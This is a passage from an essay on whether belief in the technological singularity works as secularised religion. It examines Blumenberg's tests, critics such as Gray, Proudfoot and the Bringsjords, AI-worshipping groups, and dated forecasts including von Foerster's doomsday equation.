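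Blumenberg thought that most writers who called a modern idea a secularized religious one hadn't justified the claim. Scholars had described university examinations as a secularized Last Judgment, the dandy as a descendant of the saints, and *Robinson Crusoe* as a puritan's spiritual diary. Moynihan notices the same habit today in people who accuse climate scientists, "woke" activists, and Silicon Valley of following a secular religion.

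Blumenberg based his standard of proof on the legal meaning of "secularization", the seizure of church property. In 1803 German princes divided numerous bishoprics and church estates among themselves. A historian of that event can point to a particular estate, show that the Church rightfully owned it, and show that a prince took it. Blumenberg asked for the same three things in the history of ideas. The critic has to identify the same content in theology and in the modern idea, show that it belonged to theology first, and show that it passed from theology to the modern thinker.

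He was willing to relax the second condition. Instead of proving that theologians thought of an idea first, a critic may show that it is highly specific to theology. Even this weaker test rules out many claims, because Christians had borrowed so much themselves. They took the idea of providence from the Stoics, and a modern writer could have taken it directly from the same ancient books. Early Christian writers had already accused Greek philosophers of secretly learning from the Bible. Augustine told Christians to take whatever truths the philosophers held, as the Israelites had carried off the gold and silver of Egypt.

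Blumenberg then argued that progress fails the test. In Christian eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas a believer in progress takes something visible at every moment, such as the growth of knowledge, and extends it into the future. The two beliefs also differ in mood. The first Christians longed for the end of the world, but the Church was soon praying for God to postpone it, and by the time people began to believe in progress, the end inspired more dread than hope.

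The idea of progress also had secular origins. Astronomers gained accuracy by comparing observations made over long periods, and seventeenth-century writers argued that modern literature could equal that of the ancients. Even the idea of infinite progress arose partly from disappointment. Descartes had hoped to complete physics and medicine within his lifetime, and people began to speak of endless progress once they saw that nobody would do so.

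A defender of Löwith can answer that he was asking how the idea of a goal for all history could make sense to anyone, not tracing what caused it. His answer was that it made sense only to people with a biblical idea of time. This defense works for Löwith but is of little use to critics of the singularity, who need to show that particular people took a particular belief from an earlier source.

### The conditions applied to the singularity

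Blumenberg's conditions are easy to apply to superintelligence, though he didn't write about it. Immortality looks like the best candidate for a religious idea in disguise. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013), a blog post, takes some care to identify the religious content. It argues that in Hinduism and Buddhism consciousness and personality don't carry over from one life to the next, whereas Judaism, Christianity and Islam promise that this very mind will survive. The post concludes that Kurzweil's hope is biblical because he promises the same.

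This half meets the first condition. Kurzweil wants the same person to continue, but so does almost anyone who is afraid of dying. An uploaded mind leaves its body behind, so it resembles Plato's immortal soul more than the risen body that Paul expected. Only the return of the dead closely matches the Bible.

Immortality in general clearly fails the second condition. Gilgamesh, the hero of a Mesopotamian epic, looked for a way to escape death long before there were Christians. Blumenberg points out that the idea of immortality is missing from the biblical texts written before the Jews' exile in Babylon in the sixth century BC. Early Christian authors borrowed their description of eternal life from Greek philosophy, promising an endless contemplation that he calls "fundamentally a philosopher's bliss". The resurrection of all the dead comes closer to meeting the condition, because it is specific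 to a small family of religions. According to the Book of Acts, some Athenians laughed at Paul when he preached it.

Tipler meets the third condition because he openly set out to derive the Christian resurrection from physics. Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian, meets it too. Nobody has shown a similar link for Moravec or Kurzweil, and grief is an obvious explanation for Kurzweil's wish to bring back his father. The idea of immortality therefore meets all three conditions only when it means resurrecting the dead, and only in writers who named their source.

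Blumenberg's argument fits the idea of a final transformation of the world less well than it fits progress. He could answer Löwith that believers in progress merely extrapolate from what they already see, but Vinge's event horizon is the point beyond which extrapolation fails. In that respect the singularity is closer to the Last Day than anything in Condorcet is. It still differs from Lindsey's prophecies in that people build the machines, nobody faces judgement, and Kurzweil's story has no finished state.

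Nyirkos doubts that the transformation is even very new. Transhumanists describe hardly any new forms of politics or society, and he thinks their future looks like a continuation of present trends. He compares it to the democratic age that Alexis de Tocqueville foresaw in the 1830s, "agitated and monotonous", in which constant change produces nothing different. This criticism is unfair to Vinge, who deliberately left the future undescribed. But it supports the view that the singularity shares little with Christian eschatology beyond a sudden and total change, and so meets the first condition only in outline.

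It meets the second criterion fairly easily. Blumenberg himself says that eschatology, unlike providence, is native to biblical theology. The Stoics also expected the world to burn, but they thought it would then begin again. Belief in a single end followed by a new and permanent order is much more specific.

The writers again differ on the third condition. Smart clearly borrowed from Teilhard, whom he cites, while Ulam, Vinge and Good seem to have drawn on mathematics, physics and computing. Kurzweil's case is less clear. His first three epochs, of matter, life and brains, resemble stages in Teilhard's account of evolution, and both accounts end with mind converging on a cosmic scale. But any history of the universe puts matter, life and brains in that order, so only the shared ending is evidence of borrowing. The atheist Bernal had also imagined minds merging and spreading through space.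 Kurzweil may have taken his ending from Teilhard, directly or at second hand, but nobody has proved it.

Acceleration fails the first condition because the religious and modern ideas don't share the same content, so the questions of ownership and transfer don't arise. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued that acceleration began as an apocalyptic idea, since in the Gospel of Matthew God shortens the last days for the sake of the elect. In 1532 Martin Luther objected when his colleague Philip Melanchthon gave the world another four hundred years. Blumenberg replied that shortening the time left is not the same as speeding anything up. If God ends the world in ten years instead of four hundred, events in those ten years don't have to happen any faster. Kurzweil claims that each decade will bring more change than the one before, and he doesn't expect time to run out.

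Blumenberg also offered a better explanation of why people came to care about speed. The projects of modern science take longer than a human life, so people who want to see the results must either hurry the work or live longer. He thought early hopes of lengthening life through medicine had proved impracticable, which left only hurrying. Kurzweil wants to do both. He expects technology to accelerate, including the medicine that will keep him alive long enough to benefit. Impatience to see the results explains both hopes well enough without theology.

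### Reoccupation

On this account, Kurzweil inherited rather little from Christianity, yet his books remind many readers of sermons. Blumenberg's theory of "reoccupation" helps to explain why. He thought that people often inherit questions from an earlier age rather than answers. Christians claimed to explain the whole of history, from the Creation to the Last Judgment, and so taught people to expect an explanation that the Greeks had never asked for. Modern thinkers who gave up the Christian answer still felt obliged to supply another.

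The idea of progress began as a modest observation about fields such as astronomy and literature. Philosophers expanded it until it explained the meaning and direction of all of history. Its content was modern, but it filled the place left vacant by the story of salvation. Blumenberg thought Christianity had once been in the same position. Its early converts lived among Greeks who expected a religion to explain the cosmos, so theologians read a cosmology into Genesis through allegory.

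Kurzweil's books fit this pattern closely. He starts from figures on the falling price of computing. His six epochs extend that trend to the whole life of the universe and describe how history ends, though the figures don't imply that it has an end. The same theory correctly distinguishes him from Vinge and Good. Vinge declined to say what would happen after the singularity, so he left the question of how history ends unanswered. Good asked what would follow from one kind of machine and didn't offer a meaning for history.

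Reoccupation is harder to test than Blumenberg's three conditions, because almost any answer to a large question can be said to take the place of an older one. Blumenberg also admitted that the questions might come from a human interest deeper than Christian habit. In that case, Kurzweil's question wouldn't need a special historical explanation either.

Blumenberg's friendly opponent Odo Marquard said that Blumenberg had given the secularization thesis its only chance of surviving by arguing that modern ideas inherit the function of religious ones rather than their content. Blumenberg objected that he wanted to explain why modern ideas look like disguised theology, not to concede that they are. Still, Marquard was partly right. A critic can now say that the singularity does for some people what the Last Judgment did for others, which is easier to defend than the claim that one idea descends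 from the other. But that comparison concerns what those people want from the idea, and gives little evidence of where it came from.

### John Gray against the transhumanists

The British political philosopher John Gray has done much to bring the secularization thesis to general readers. "Modern politics is a chapter in the history of religion," he wrote at the start of *Black Mass* (2007). Drawing on Cohn's history of medieval sects, he argued that communists, Nazis and the Americans who hoped to remake Iraq had all inherited the Christian belief that history leads to a final deliverance.

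Gray turned to technology in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), named after the Soviet body charged with preserving Lenin's corpse. Leonid Krasin, an engineer who helped arrange the embalming, was among the Bolsheviks who hoped science would one day raise the dead. Gray presents Kurzweil as a later believer in the same kind of salvation, and in *Seven Types of Atheism* (2018) he describes transhumanism as a technological version of monotheism. He argues that people who expect science to free them from death still believe in redemption, though they have given up God. In his view, a consistent atheist would accept that humans are animals and die as animals do, and that history has no direction.

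Gray's case is strongest for Russia, where historians can connect Krasin's circle with Fedorov's ideas about resurrection, and those ideas with Fedorov's faith. It is much weaker for California, where he argues mainly from resemblance and describes redemption so broadly that Lenin, the planners of the Iraq war and Kurzweil all seek it. Almost any movement would meet Blumenberg's first condition under that description, so meeting it is no evidence for Gray's case.

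Gray can reply that Kurzweil absorbed the hope from a Christian culture without having to read about it. But Hughes's Buddhist examples count against this, as they did against Geraci, and Chinese emperors sent expeditions to find the elixir of life before Christ was born. Gray also sees humans as animals that fear death and can imagine escaping it. If he is right, some of us will try to escape it whether or not anyone has told us about heaven. This seems to me the most damaging objection to his account, because it relies on nothing he would deny.

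Gray's criticism of progress, like Nietzsche's, does not count against Good's argument. Gray accepts that knowledge and technology accumulate, but he denies that this makes people wiser or kinder. In his view, any gain in ethics or politics can therefore be lost.

### Several kinds of time at once

A 2024 article in the journal *Religion* rejects the choice between reading the singularity as science and reading it as religion. It builds on work by Helge Jordheim, a Norwegian historian, and Lorenz Trein, a scholar of religion, who argue that people in a single period live with several understandings of history at once. Some expect steady progress, some expect God to act, and others see God acting through progress. On this view, "secularization" is one of the stories modern people tell about themselves, and historians shouldn't treat it as a neutral description of what happened to everyone.

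The article describes three positions in the dispute over the singularity. Secular transhumanists such as Bostrom and More try to keep religion out of it. The theologian Oliver Dürr calls their hopes a "pseudo-eschatology", which separates them from Christianity. Each side defines itself partly by rejecting the other, and both have reason to ignore a third group, who see no conflict between religion and transhumanism. This group includes Tipler, Kurzweil in his more spiritual passages, liberal theologians, and organised Mormon and Buddhist transhumanists. The article traces the same three positions back to the eighteenth century.

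This exposes a weakness in Blumenberg's conditions. They assume that an idea passes from a religious owner to a separate, secular one. Priestley believed that God brought about progress through science, so he never took the idea out of theology. A historian who insists on a one-way transfer will find none in his case, although his belief in progress was thoroughly religious. The failure to document a transfer is therefore weaker evidence against religious influence in the English and American tradition, where many believers thought as Priestley did, than it would be in Voltaire's France.

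But coexistence can't show that any particular person was influenced. It explains why the dispute persists and why Kurzweil can discuss price curves in one chapter and God in another, but it doesn't show whether his belief in the curves depended on his ideas about God.

The article is less persuasive about AI itself. It treats the expectation of a single superintelligence as a holdover from the field's early days, because companies and governments are now building many different systems for their own purposes. But Good's argument requires only one machine that can improve on its designers' work, however many others there are.

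## Whether the movement works as a religion

An idea can function as a religion whatever its origin. Some critics would call the singularity movement a religion if it gives people hope, company and relief from the fear of death, even if nobody could trace its ideas to the Bible. Whether they are right depends on the definition of religion, which scholars have never agreed on.

### Definitions by content and by function

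In 1871 the English anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion by its content, as belief in spiritual beings. Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, objected that some Buddhists have no gods. In 1912 he defined religion as a set of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites people in one moral community. Later sociologists defined religion more broadly, by its function, as whatever gives a group meaning, fellowship and a way of coping with death.

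A political party isn't a religion by Tylor's definition. By a functional definition, whether it is one depends on the member. A French communist in the 1930s could get a purpose, friends, songs and holidays from the party, along with the consolation that the cause would outlive him. Someone who only pays an annual subscription gets almost none of this.

Football clubs pass the functional test for religion more easily than the singularity movement does. Durkheim thought that people first sensed something sacred in the excitement of a crowd, and a full stadium produces that kind of excitement. Supporters sing together, wear the club's colours and bring up their children to be loyal to it. Fans of the Hamburg club HSV can choose a grave in a special section of a cemetery near the stadium. A critic who calls the singularity movement a religion in this sense is therefore grouping it with football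 clubs, and still has to explain what is wrong with that.

Belief in superintelligence falls outside Tylor's definition of religion, because Good, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky expect a machine, not a spirit. Some dictionaries define religion as belief in a superhuman power rather than a supernatural one, and a superintelligence would be superhuman. But these definitions usually also require that believers worship the power, and Yudkowsky has spent most of his career trying to prevent a superintelligence from taking over.

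Belief in the singularity does different things for different people. It offers Kurzweil an escape from death and perhaps a chance to see his father again. Many of Yudkowsky's readers have found friends and a sense of purpose through his writing, and since 2011 some of them have gathered each winter to sing at a secular solstice celebration. But his forecast that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence is unlikely to comfort them. An engineer who merely finds Good's argument sound may get neither comfort nor company from it.

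### Fieldwork and surveys

Geraci, who proposed the four apocalyptic features, interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online virtual world, for his 2010 book. According to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he was also a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. In *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, a reading for students at Augsburg University, he writes that the religious promises of Apocalyptic AI give people "solace and hope", while its scientific claims base that hope on technology's successes.

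Interviews like these can show that the idea consoles some people, but not how many. Second Life devotees are also an unusual group to ask, because they already enjoy spending time in a virtual body.

Singler, who found both hope and despair in her fieldwork among transhumanists, has studied one episode as "implicit religion". The term comes from Edward Bailey, an Anglican priest who looked for religious kinds of commitment in secular places, including a pub. Her *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong in 2010. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped create it. The title compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are infinite. The two arguments have a similar structure, but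 a person can work through either without being moved by it.

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations that Shanahan, an AI researcher, held with the chatbot Claude 3 Opus, one of 43,000 words on consciousness and one of 14,000 words, mostly on the end of the world. It traces the chatbot's imagery to scriptures, new religious movements, science fiction and little-known online communities. The conversations show that such systems can readily recombine religious ideas about AI. However, Shanahan steered them towards these themes, and two conversations can't show what any group of people believes.

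In Hughes's surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, conducted between 2003 and 2007, nearly two-thirds of the members who replied called themselves atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular, and about a quarter called themselves religious or spiritual. The respondents were volunteers from one association, and not all of them expected a singularity, but the figures suggest that most transhumanists have no religion in Tylor's sense. They don't show whether transhumanism functions as a religion for them, because an atheist may still rely on technology for what other people get from a church.

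### Way of the Future, Mormon transhumanists and the Turing Church

A few groups are more clearly religious. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future to worship AI. Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, quotes the group's US tax filing, which gave its purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski explained in 2017 that by a god he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a being that makes lightning, and he asked what else anyone would call it.

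Anthony Levandowski closed his church, Way of the Future, in 2021 and gave its funds, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights charity. The sum had barely changed since 2017, so few people can have been donating. In 2023 he reopened the church, whose god is an AI that nobody has built yet, and said that a couple of thousand people were joining him. There is little sign of such a congregation.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in Utah in 2006, is more substantial. Mormons traditionally teach that God has a physical body and that people can become like God, so they have less trouble than most Christians with the idea of gradually perfecting human beings. Lincoln Cannon, the association's president for its first decade, told Epstein that he considers the resurrection of the dead and the singularity "the same thing." When Epstein compared him with Kurzweil, Cannon politely disagreed,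 saying that Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist yet.

In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) says the association is not a church and has no formal link to one, though it supports members in their own religions. He describes the Turing Church, which the Italian physicist Giulio Prisco started, as essentially a discussion group looking for common ground among religiously inclined transhumanists. Prisco hopes future science will find a way to bring back the dead. Some people suspected the group of secrecy, but Cannon, who took part, says it closed some discussions only to keep them focused.

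Cannon was answering Matthew Bailey, a writer for the transhumanist *H+ Magazine*, who had insisted that the singularity was not a religion and worried that religious language would stop people from taking it seriously. Cannon agrees that the singularity is not in itself a religion, but he does not consider the comparison an insult. He says it will put off people who look down on religion, but that nothing is more motivating for those who feel religion's significance. He rejects blind faith, including blind faith that technology will turn out well. He recommends trusting that people can and should work for good outcomes by reducing the risks, and he considers this faith just as religious as the blind kind.

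This is a good answer to critics who use "religious" to mean "stupid". It doesn't show whether a singularity will happen, because false beliefs can motivate people too. Cannon, an openly religious transhumanist, adds that he doesn't necessarily consider himself a Singularitarian, so he is an awkward example of a believer in a religion of the singularity.

### Proudfoot on the fear of death

In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticises "techno-supernaturalism", her term for the hope that people will live for ever as software. She relies on terror management theory, a psychological theory that people want to live but know they will die, and would be crippled by terror if they didn't believe in immortality or powerful protectors. Believers in the singularity expect both, because they think godlike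 machines will resurrect people and look after them. Proudfoot calls this belief a "new-and-improved therapy for death anxiety".

She argues that the therapy doesn't work. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern of information, who survives if a computer runs the same pattern. But suppose that after Anna dies, engineers start two copies of her pattern, one on the internet and the other in a robot near a distant star. If having the pattern is enough to be Anna, then both copies are Anna and must be the same person as each other, though they are light years apart and know nothing of each other's lives. Moravec replies that both are Anna at first and become different people as their experiences diverge. This doesn't remove the contradiction, because each later person is still supposed to be the same person as Anna. A defender can say instead that Anna continues in some looser way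 as both copies, but then neither copy is Anna, and she has not escaped death.

Kurzweil concedes that a copy of him made while he was still alive would not be him. He keeps the pattern theory "despite these dilemmas", and Proudfoot takes this as a sign of faith. She finds another sign in the descriptions of posthuman life. The medieval rabbi Maimonides wrote that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and Bostrom promises a happiness equally beyond human imagination.

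Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, replies in the same volume that Proudfoot is nitpicking. He says that almost everything about his body and mind has changed since childhood, and that he is the same person only because the change was continuous. By this reasoning, someone could survive the slow replacement of parts of the body with electronics. But Heylighen agrees with her about resurrection, the most religious part of the movement's hopes, because a machine that recreated him decades after his death would not preserve that continuity.

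Proudfoot's psychological claim has less support than her argument about copies. She cites terror management theory but no evidence that people who fear death more are likelier to believe in uploading. One of the theory's standard findings is that people defend their own culture more strongly after thinking about death, but 21 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment of this kind with over 2,000 participants and found no such effect. Fear of death is still a plausible reason to hope for uploading. But it doesn't explain Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction well, since they expect nobody to gain immortality or protection. Proudfoot acknowledges in a note that her diagnosis doesn't make the singularity hypothesis false.

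### Bringsjord on faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), an abstract that grew into a chapter, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute ask what could justify belief in something both momentous and unseen, such as a miracle or the arrival of the singularity within a century. They recognise three bases for such a belief: rationalists require a deductive proof or argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. The Bringsjords maintain that every abstract argument for the singularity fails. They add that the observable evidence in 2011 also counted against it, because a sharp toddler used language far better than any machine. They conclude that believers must be fideists, and that fideism has no place in science or engineering.

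In the finished chapter, written with a third co-author, Paul Bello, they drew a conclusion only about people who believe in the singularity. They made clear that they were not predicting it would never come.

Vinge answered that pure deduction is little use outside mathematics. He wrote that people who plan for an uncertain future have to imagine several scenarios and then watch for signs of which one is coming true. As his answer shows, the Bringsjords' scheme leaves out the ordinary evidence that makes a conclusion probable without proving it. Nobody can directly perceive next year's inflation or deduce it with certainty, but a central bank that forecasts it isn't relying on faith. A commenter in the forum thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* objected more simply that someone who believes a thing because of arguments is not a fideist, even if the arguments are bad.

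Chatbots now converse better than any toddler, so by the Bringsjords' own standard, the visible evidence has begun to favour the prediction. Their charge still applies to anyone whose confidence wouldn't have changed if language models had failed.

### The AI industry as a church

More recent critics have turned their attention from believers in the singularity to the AI industry as a whole. Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that tech culture keeps recycling the patterns of traditional religion because people evolved those patterns to cope with their anxieties about life and death. His main examples are Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, along with Cannon and Roko's thought experiment. He calls the thought experiment a larger and more influential belief community than the church, but nobody organised a community around it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned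 the subject for years, and in a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, about four in five of those who answered said it had never made them anxious. Epstein's examples show that religions of AI exist, but they come from the edges of the industry, and he gives much less evidence about the engineers at its centre.

Shullenberger (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, published in the Washington Post in August, that technology companies used to concern themselves with means and now pursue ultimate ends. He compares Silicon Valley with the "burned-over district", the part of New York State where religious revivals in the early nineteenth century produced new movements, including Mormonism. The rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company reminds him of feuding sects. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, which is a little like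 a schism. But engineers also left Fairchild Semiconductor to found Intel for reasons unrelated to theology, so such a split need not be religious.

Shullenberger cites the teenage Yudkowsky, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life", as evidence that superintelligence was the goal and not a tool for reaching other goals. The meaning of life is certainly a religious sort of question, but the word "interim" suggests that Yudkowsky saw superintelligence as a means of answering it. He didn't know the meaning of life, thought a greater mind might be able to find out, and concluded that building one was the best thing to do in the meantime.

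In November the essayist Sam Kahn went further in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (2026), basing his case mostly on a handful of texts he had been reading for a course. He starts with Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, which he considers a sermon rather than an economic forecast. He compares Musk to preachers who ask people to give their money away because the millennium is coming, since Musk sells cars, rockets and AI to people who have just heard that they won't need their savings. Kahn may be right about the salesmanship, but a prediction can be self-serving and badly wrong about economics without being religious.

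Kahn also discusses Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether people live in a computer simulation. The religious theme is in the paper itself, which compares the simulators to gods and says that they might reward or punish people in an afterlife. But Kahn misreports the argument as a claim that people probably live in a simulation. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations die out before they could run such simulations, nearly none of those that survive want to, or people almost certainly live in one. He suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among them, which gives the third odds of about one in three, far less confidence than most founders of religions have expressed in their doctrines.

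People in the AI industry use plenty of religious language themselves. National Catholic Reporter quotes Hinton calling AI "godlike" and Altman describing a "magic intelligence in the sky". Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, says that people at parties in San Francisco joke about "building God", but that nobody she has met means it literally. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) also rejects the idea that AI fills a hole left by religion. She finds the work meaningful and urgent, yet she still feels that something is missing, attends churches and synagogues, and prays without being sure that anyone is listening. If AI served as her religion, she would hardly need to look for one elsewhere. Hers is only one case, and she has an interest in how outsiders see her company, but critics who say that AI has replaced God for its builders seldom offer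 evidence as direct.

In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres places both the people who want to speed AI up and the people who fear it within one futuristic faith, and sees their quarrel as a "clash of eschatologies." Catholics and Protestants also disagree within one religion, but they recite a common creed. If Brennan is right that people who hold one of these views need not hold the others, it is hard to say what creed the two AI camps would share.

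### Yudkowsky on causes and cults

Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known founder, had considered much of this long before. His principles of 2000 required that the singularity be a natural event, and in his December 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" he argued that all causes tend to become cultish. He compared this tendency to the way heat spreads from a warm room to a cold one. People naturally favour their own group, praise its central idea too much and turn on critics, so a cause can become cultish without any hidden flaw, simply because its supporters are human. He concluded that a group must keep working against the tendency, and just as hard when its goal is worthy. He thought it more useful to ask how cultish a group is, and in what respects, than whether it is a cult.

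If Yudkowsky is right, a critic who finds devotion, jargon and a revered leader among Singularitarians has learned something about people but very little about machines. This argument serves Yudkowsky's interests, since he was that leader. But it leaves him open to scrutiny, because a group that admits it is in danger of developing these traits can't object when outsiders look for them.

Critics who look for cult-like behavior in the movement have found some. A few people who had broken with the rationalist community formed a group that journalists call the Zizians, and American prosecutors have since charged several people linked to it with murder. The wider community shows less obedience than a cult leader would normally expect. Its members argue with Yudkowsky in public, often about whether he is far too pessimistic, and many people who admired his early writing now work at the AI companies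 he wants governments to stop.

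## Prophecy and forecast: how dated predictions are made and how they have fared

Several of the movement's leading figures have said when they expect the singularity, and anyone can check those dates. To critics, this looks like Hal Lindsey counting forty years from the founding of Israel. Kurzweil says that he extrapolates from data. Both men predict a year, so the difference has to lie in how they reached it.

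### What makes a prediction a forecast

A forecaster states the data, explains how they lead to the predicted outcome, gives a range of error, and says what result would show the forecast to be wrong. A prophet asks people to trust a scripture, a vision or the prophet's own standing. Most predictions fall between the two. Lindsey gave a starting year and a rough length of time, so his prediction could fail, and it did when the 1980s ended without a Rapture. But he connected the founding of Israel with the end of the world only through his reading of a verse, so nobody could have improved his estimate by collecting more data.

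In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, sorted predictions about AI by method. They distinguish causal models, which work out a result from how a system operates, from non-causal ones, which extend a trend without explaining it. Their example of a successful non-causal model is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Other predictors group AI with similar technologies and assume it will follow the same path, argue from philosophy, or rely on an authority.

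They also recommend restating each prediction as something people could observe. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs little restating, since a machine passes if judges who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a person. When the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in about 2040, readers had to work out what would count as one. The term "the singularity" is usually just as vague, which allowed Altman to announce that it had arrived and, some months later, that it was about to arrive.

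### Why one kind of growth reaches infinity

Predictions of the singularity often start from a growth curve, and two kinds of curve are easy to confuse. Let *N* be the size of whatever is growing and *t* the time. In exponential growth, the increase is proportional to the size:

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, which gives *N* = *N*₀e^(*at*),

where *a* is a constant and *N*₀ is the size at the start. The doubling time is about 0.69/*a* and never changes. Something that grows at 2% a year doubles roughly every 35 years for as long as the growth lasts. It becomes enormous, but on any given date it is still finite.

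In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with size. One way to write this is

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+1/*k*),

where *k* is a positive constant, unrelated to the *k* in Good's process. Dividing both sides by *N*^(1+1/*k*) and integrating gives

*N*^(−1/*k*) = *N*₀^(−1/*k*) − *at*/*k*.

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t*\* = (*k*/*a*)*N*₀^(−1/*k*). The left-hand side can approach zero only if *N* grows without limit, so *N* goes to infinity at that date. Rearranging gives *N* = *K*/(*t*\* − *t*)^*k*, where *K* = (*k*/*a*)^*k*.

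Doubling times show the difference. Suppose a population takes 1,000 years to double, then 500 years to double again, then 250, and so on. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … is 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. If every doubling took 1,000 years, infinitely many would take forever.

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) points out that an exponential function such as 2^*t* has no mathematical singularity, unlike 1/(1 − *t*), which has one at *t* = 1. He adds that the shape of the curve depends on how one measures intelligence, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Walsh doubted that machine intelligence would ever grow explosively but still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, so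 a forecast of when machines will surpass people does not necessarily predict an intelligence explosion at that date.

A hyperbolic growth formula gives a date at which a population or economy would become infinite. No real population or economy can, so the formula must stop working before then, and it doesn't predict what will happen instead.

### Henry Adams's square roots

The American historian Henry Adams finished *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* on 1 January 1909. Steinhart thinks he was probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity. Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and proposed that human thought also passes through phases. In his scheme, a religious phase lasted until about 1600, followed by a mechanical phase, the age of Galileo and Descartes, and then an electric phase that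 began with the dynamo.

Adams assumed, by analogy with the "law of squares" in electricity, that the speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before. He also assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the previous one's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last √300 years, which he rounded to 17.5, and end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is a little over four, so a final "ethereal" phase would end in 1921, when thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities".

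Adams then supposed that the mechanical phase had lasted a hundred years longer, and said the final phase would end in about 2025. The arithmetic is right, because √400 is 20, √20 is about 4.5, and 2000 + 20 + 4.5 is 2024.5. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives only this later date, which makes Adams look more prescient than he was. He mentioned the later date to show that another century would hardly matter.

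The method's results depend on the unit of time, which is a worse problem than its failure in 1921. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so calculated in months the electric phase lasted only five years. The ethereal phase would then have taken less than eight months, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. The series also has no natural end. Repeated square roots of 300 approach 1 rather than 0, so Adams could have kept adding phases of roughly a year each forever.

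He called the calculation an imaginary "ideal case" and left it to physicists to find the real formula. He also said that, after the last phase, thought might either stand still indefinitely or gain control of cosmic forces, so it is hard to think of anything he could have seen in 1921 that would have proved him wrong.

### The doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, did much better. In November 1960 they published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population at dates from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for a formula that fitted them.

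They began with a mechanism. In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space, and fruit flies in a milk bottle soon stop increasing. People can communicate, however, and cooperate against nature. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger population therefore finds better ways to live and grows faster, which makes its growth hyperbolic. Their best fit was

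*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. Since the exponent is nearly 1, the population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left. The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7%.

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when about 3.0 billion were alive. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the population was a little over 6.1 billion, and 26.6 billion for 2020, more than three times the actual population of just under 7.9 billion.

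The fit gave a date of 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026, with an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, so it pointed to some time between 2021 and 2032. The exact day was a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In 2026 it also fell on a Friday. Von Foerster and his colleagues ran the formula backwards for fun, and found that the population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

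They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These narrowing margins show only that earlier figures lay near the same curve, and do not guarantee that later ones would.

Population growth fell below the rate the formula implied because people had fewer children. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. That is about right for total population, but the growth rate diverged earlier. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years left, which comes to 2.9% in 1993. The actual rate was about 1.5% and had been falling since the late 1960s. Population was at first higher than the formula predicted, reaching about 4.1 billion in 1975 when the formula gave 3.6 billion, so the slowdown took decades to bring the total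 below the formula's figure.

Population growth had to slow at some point anyway. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is shorter than the nine months a pregnancy takes.

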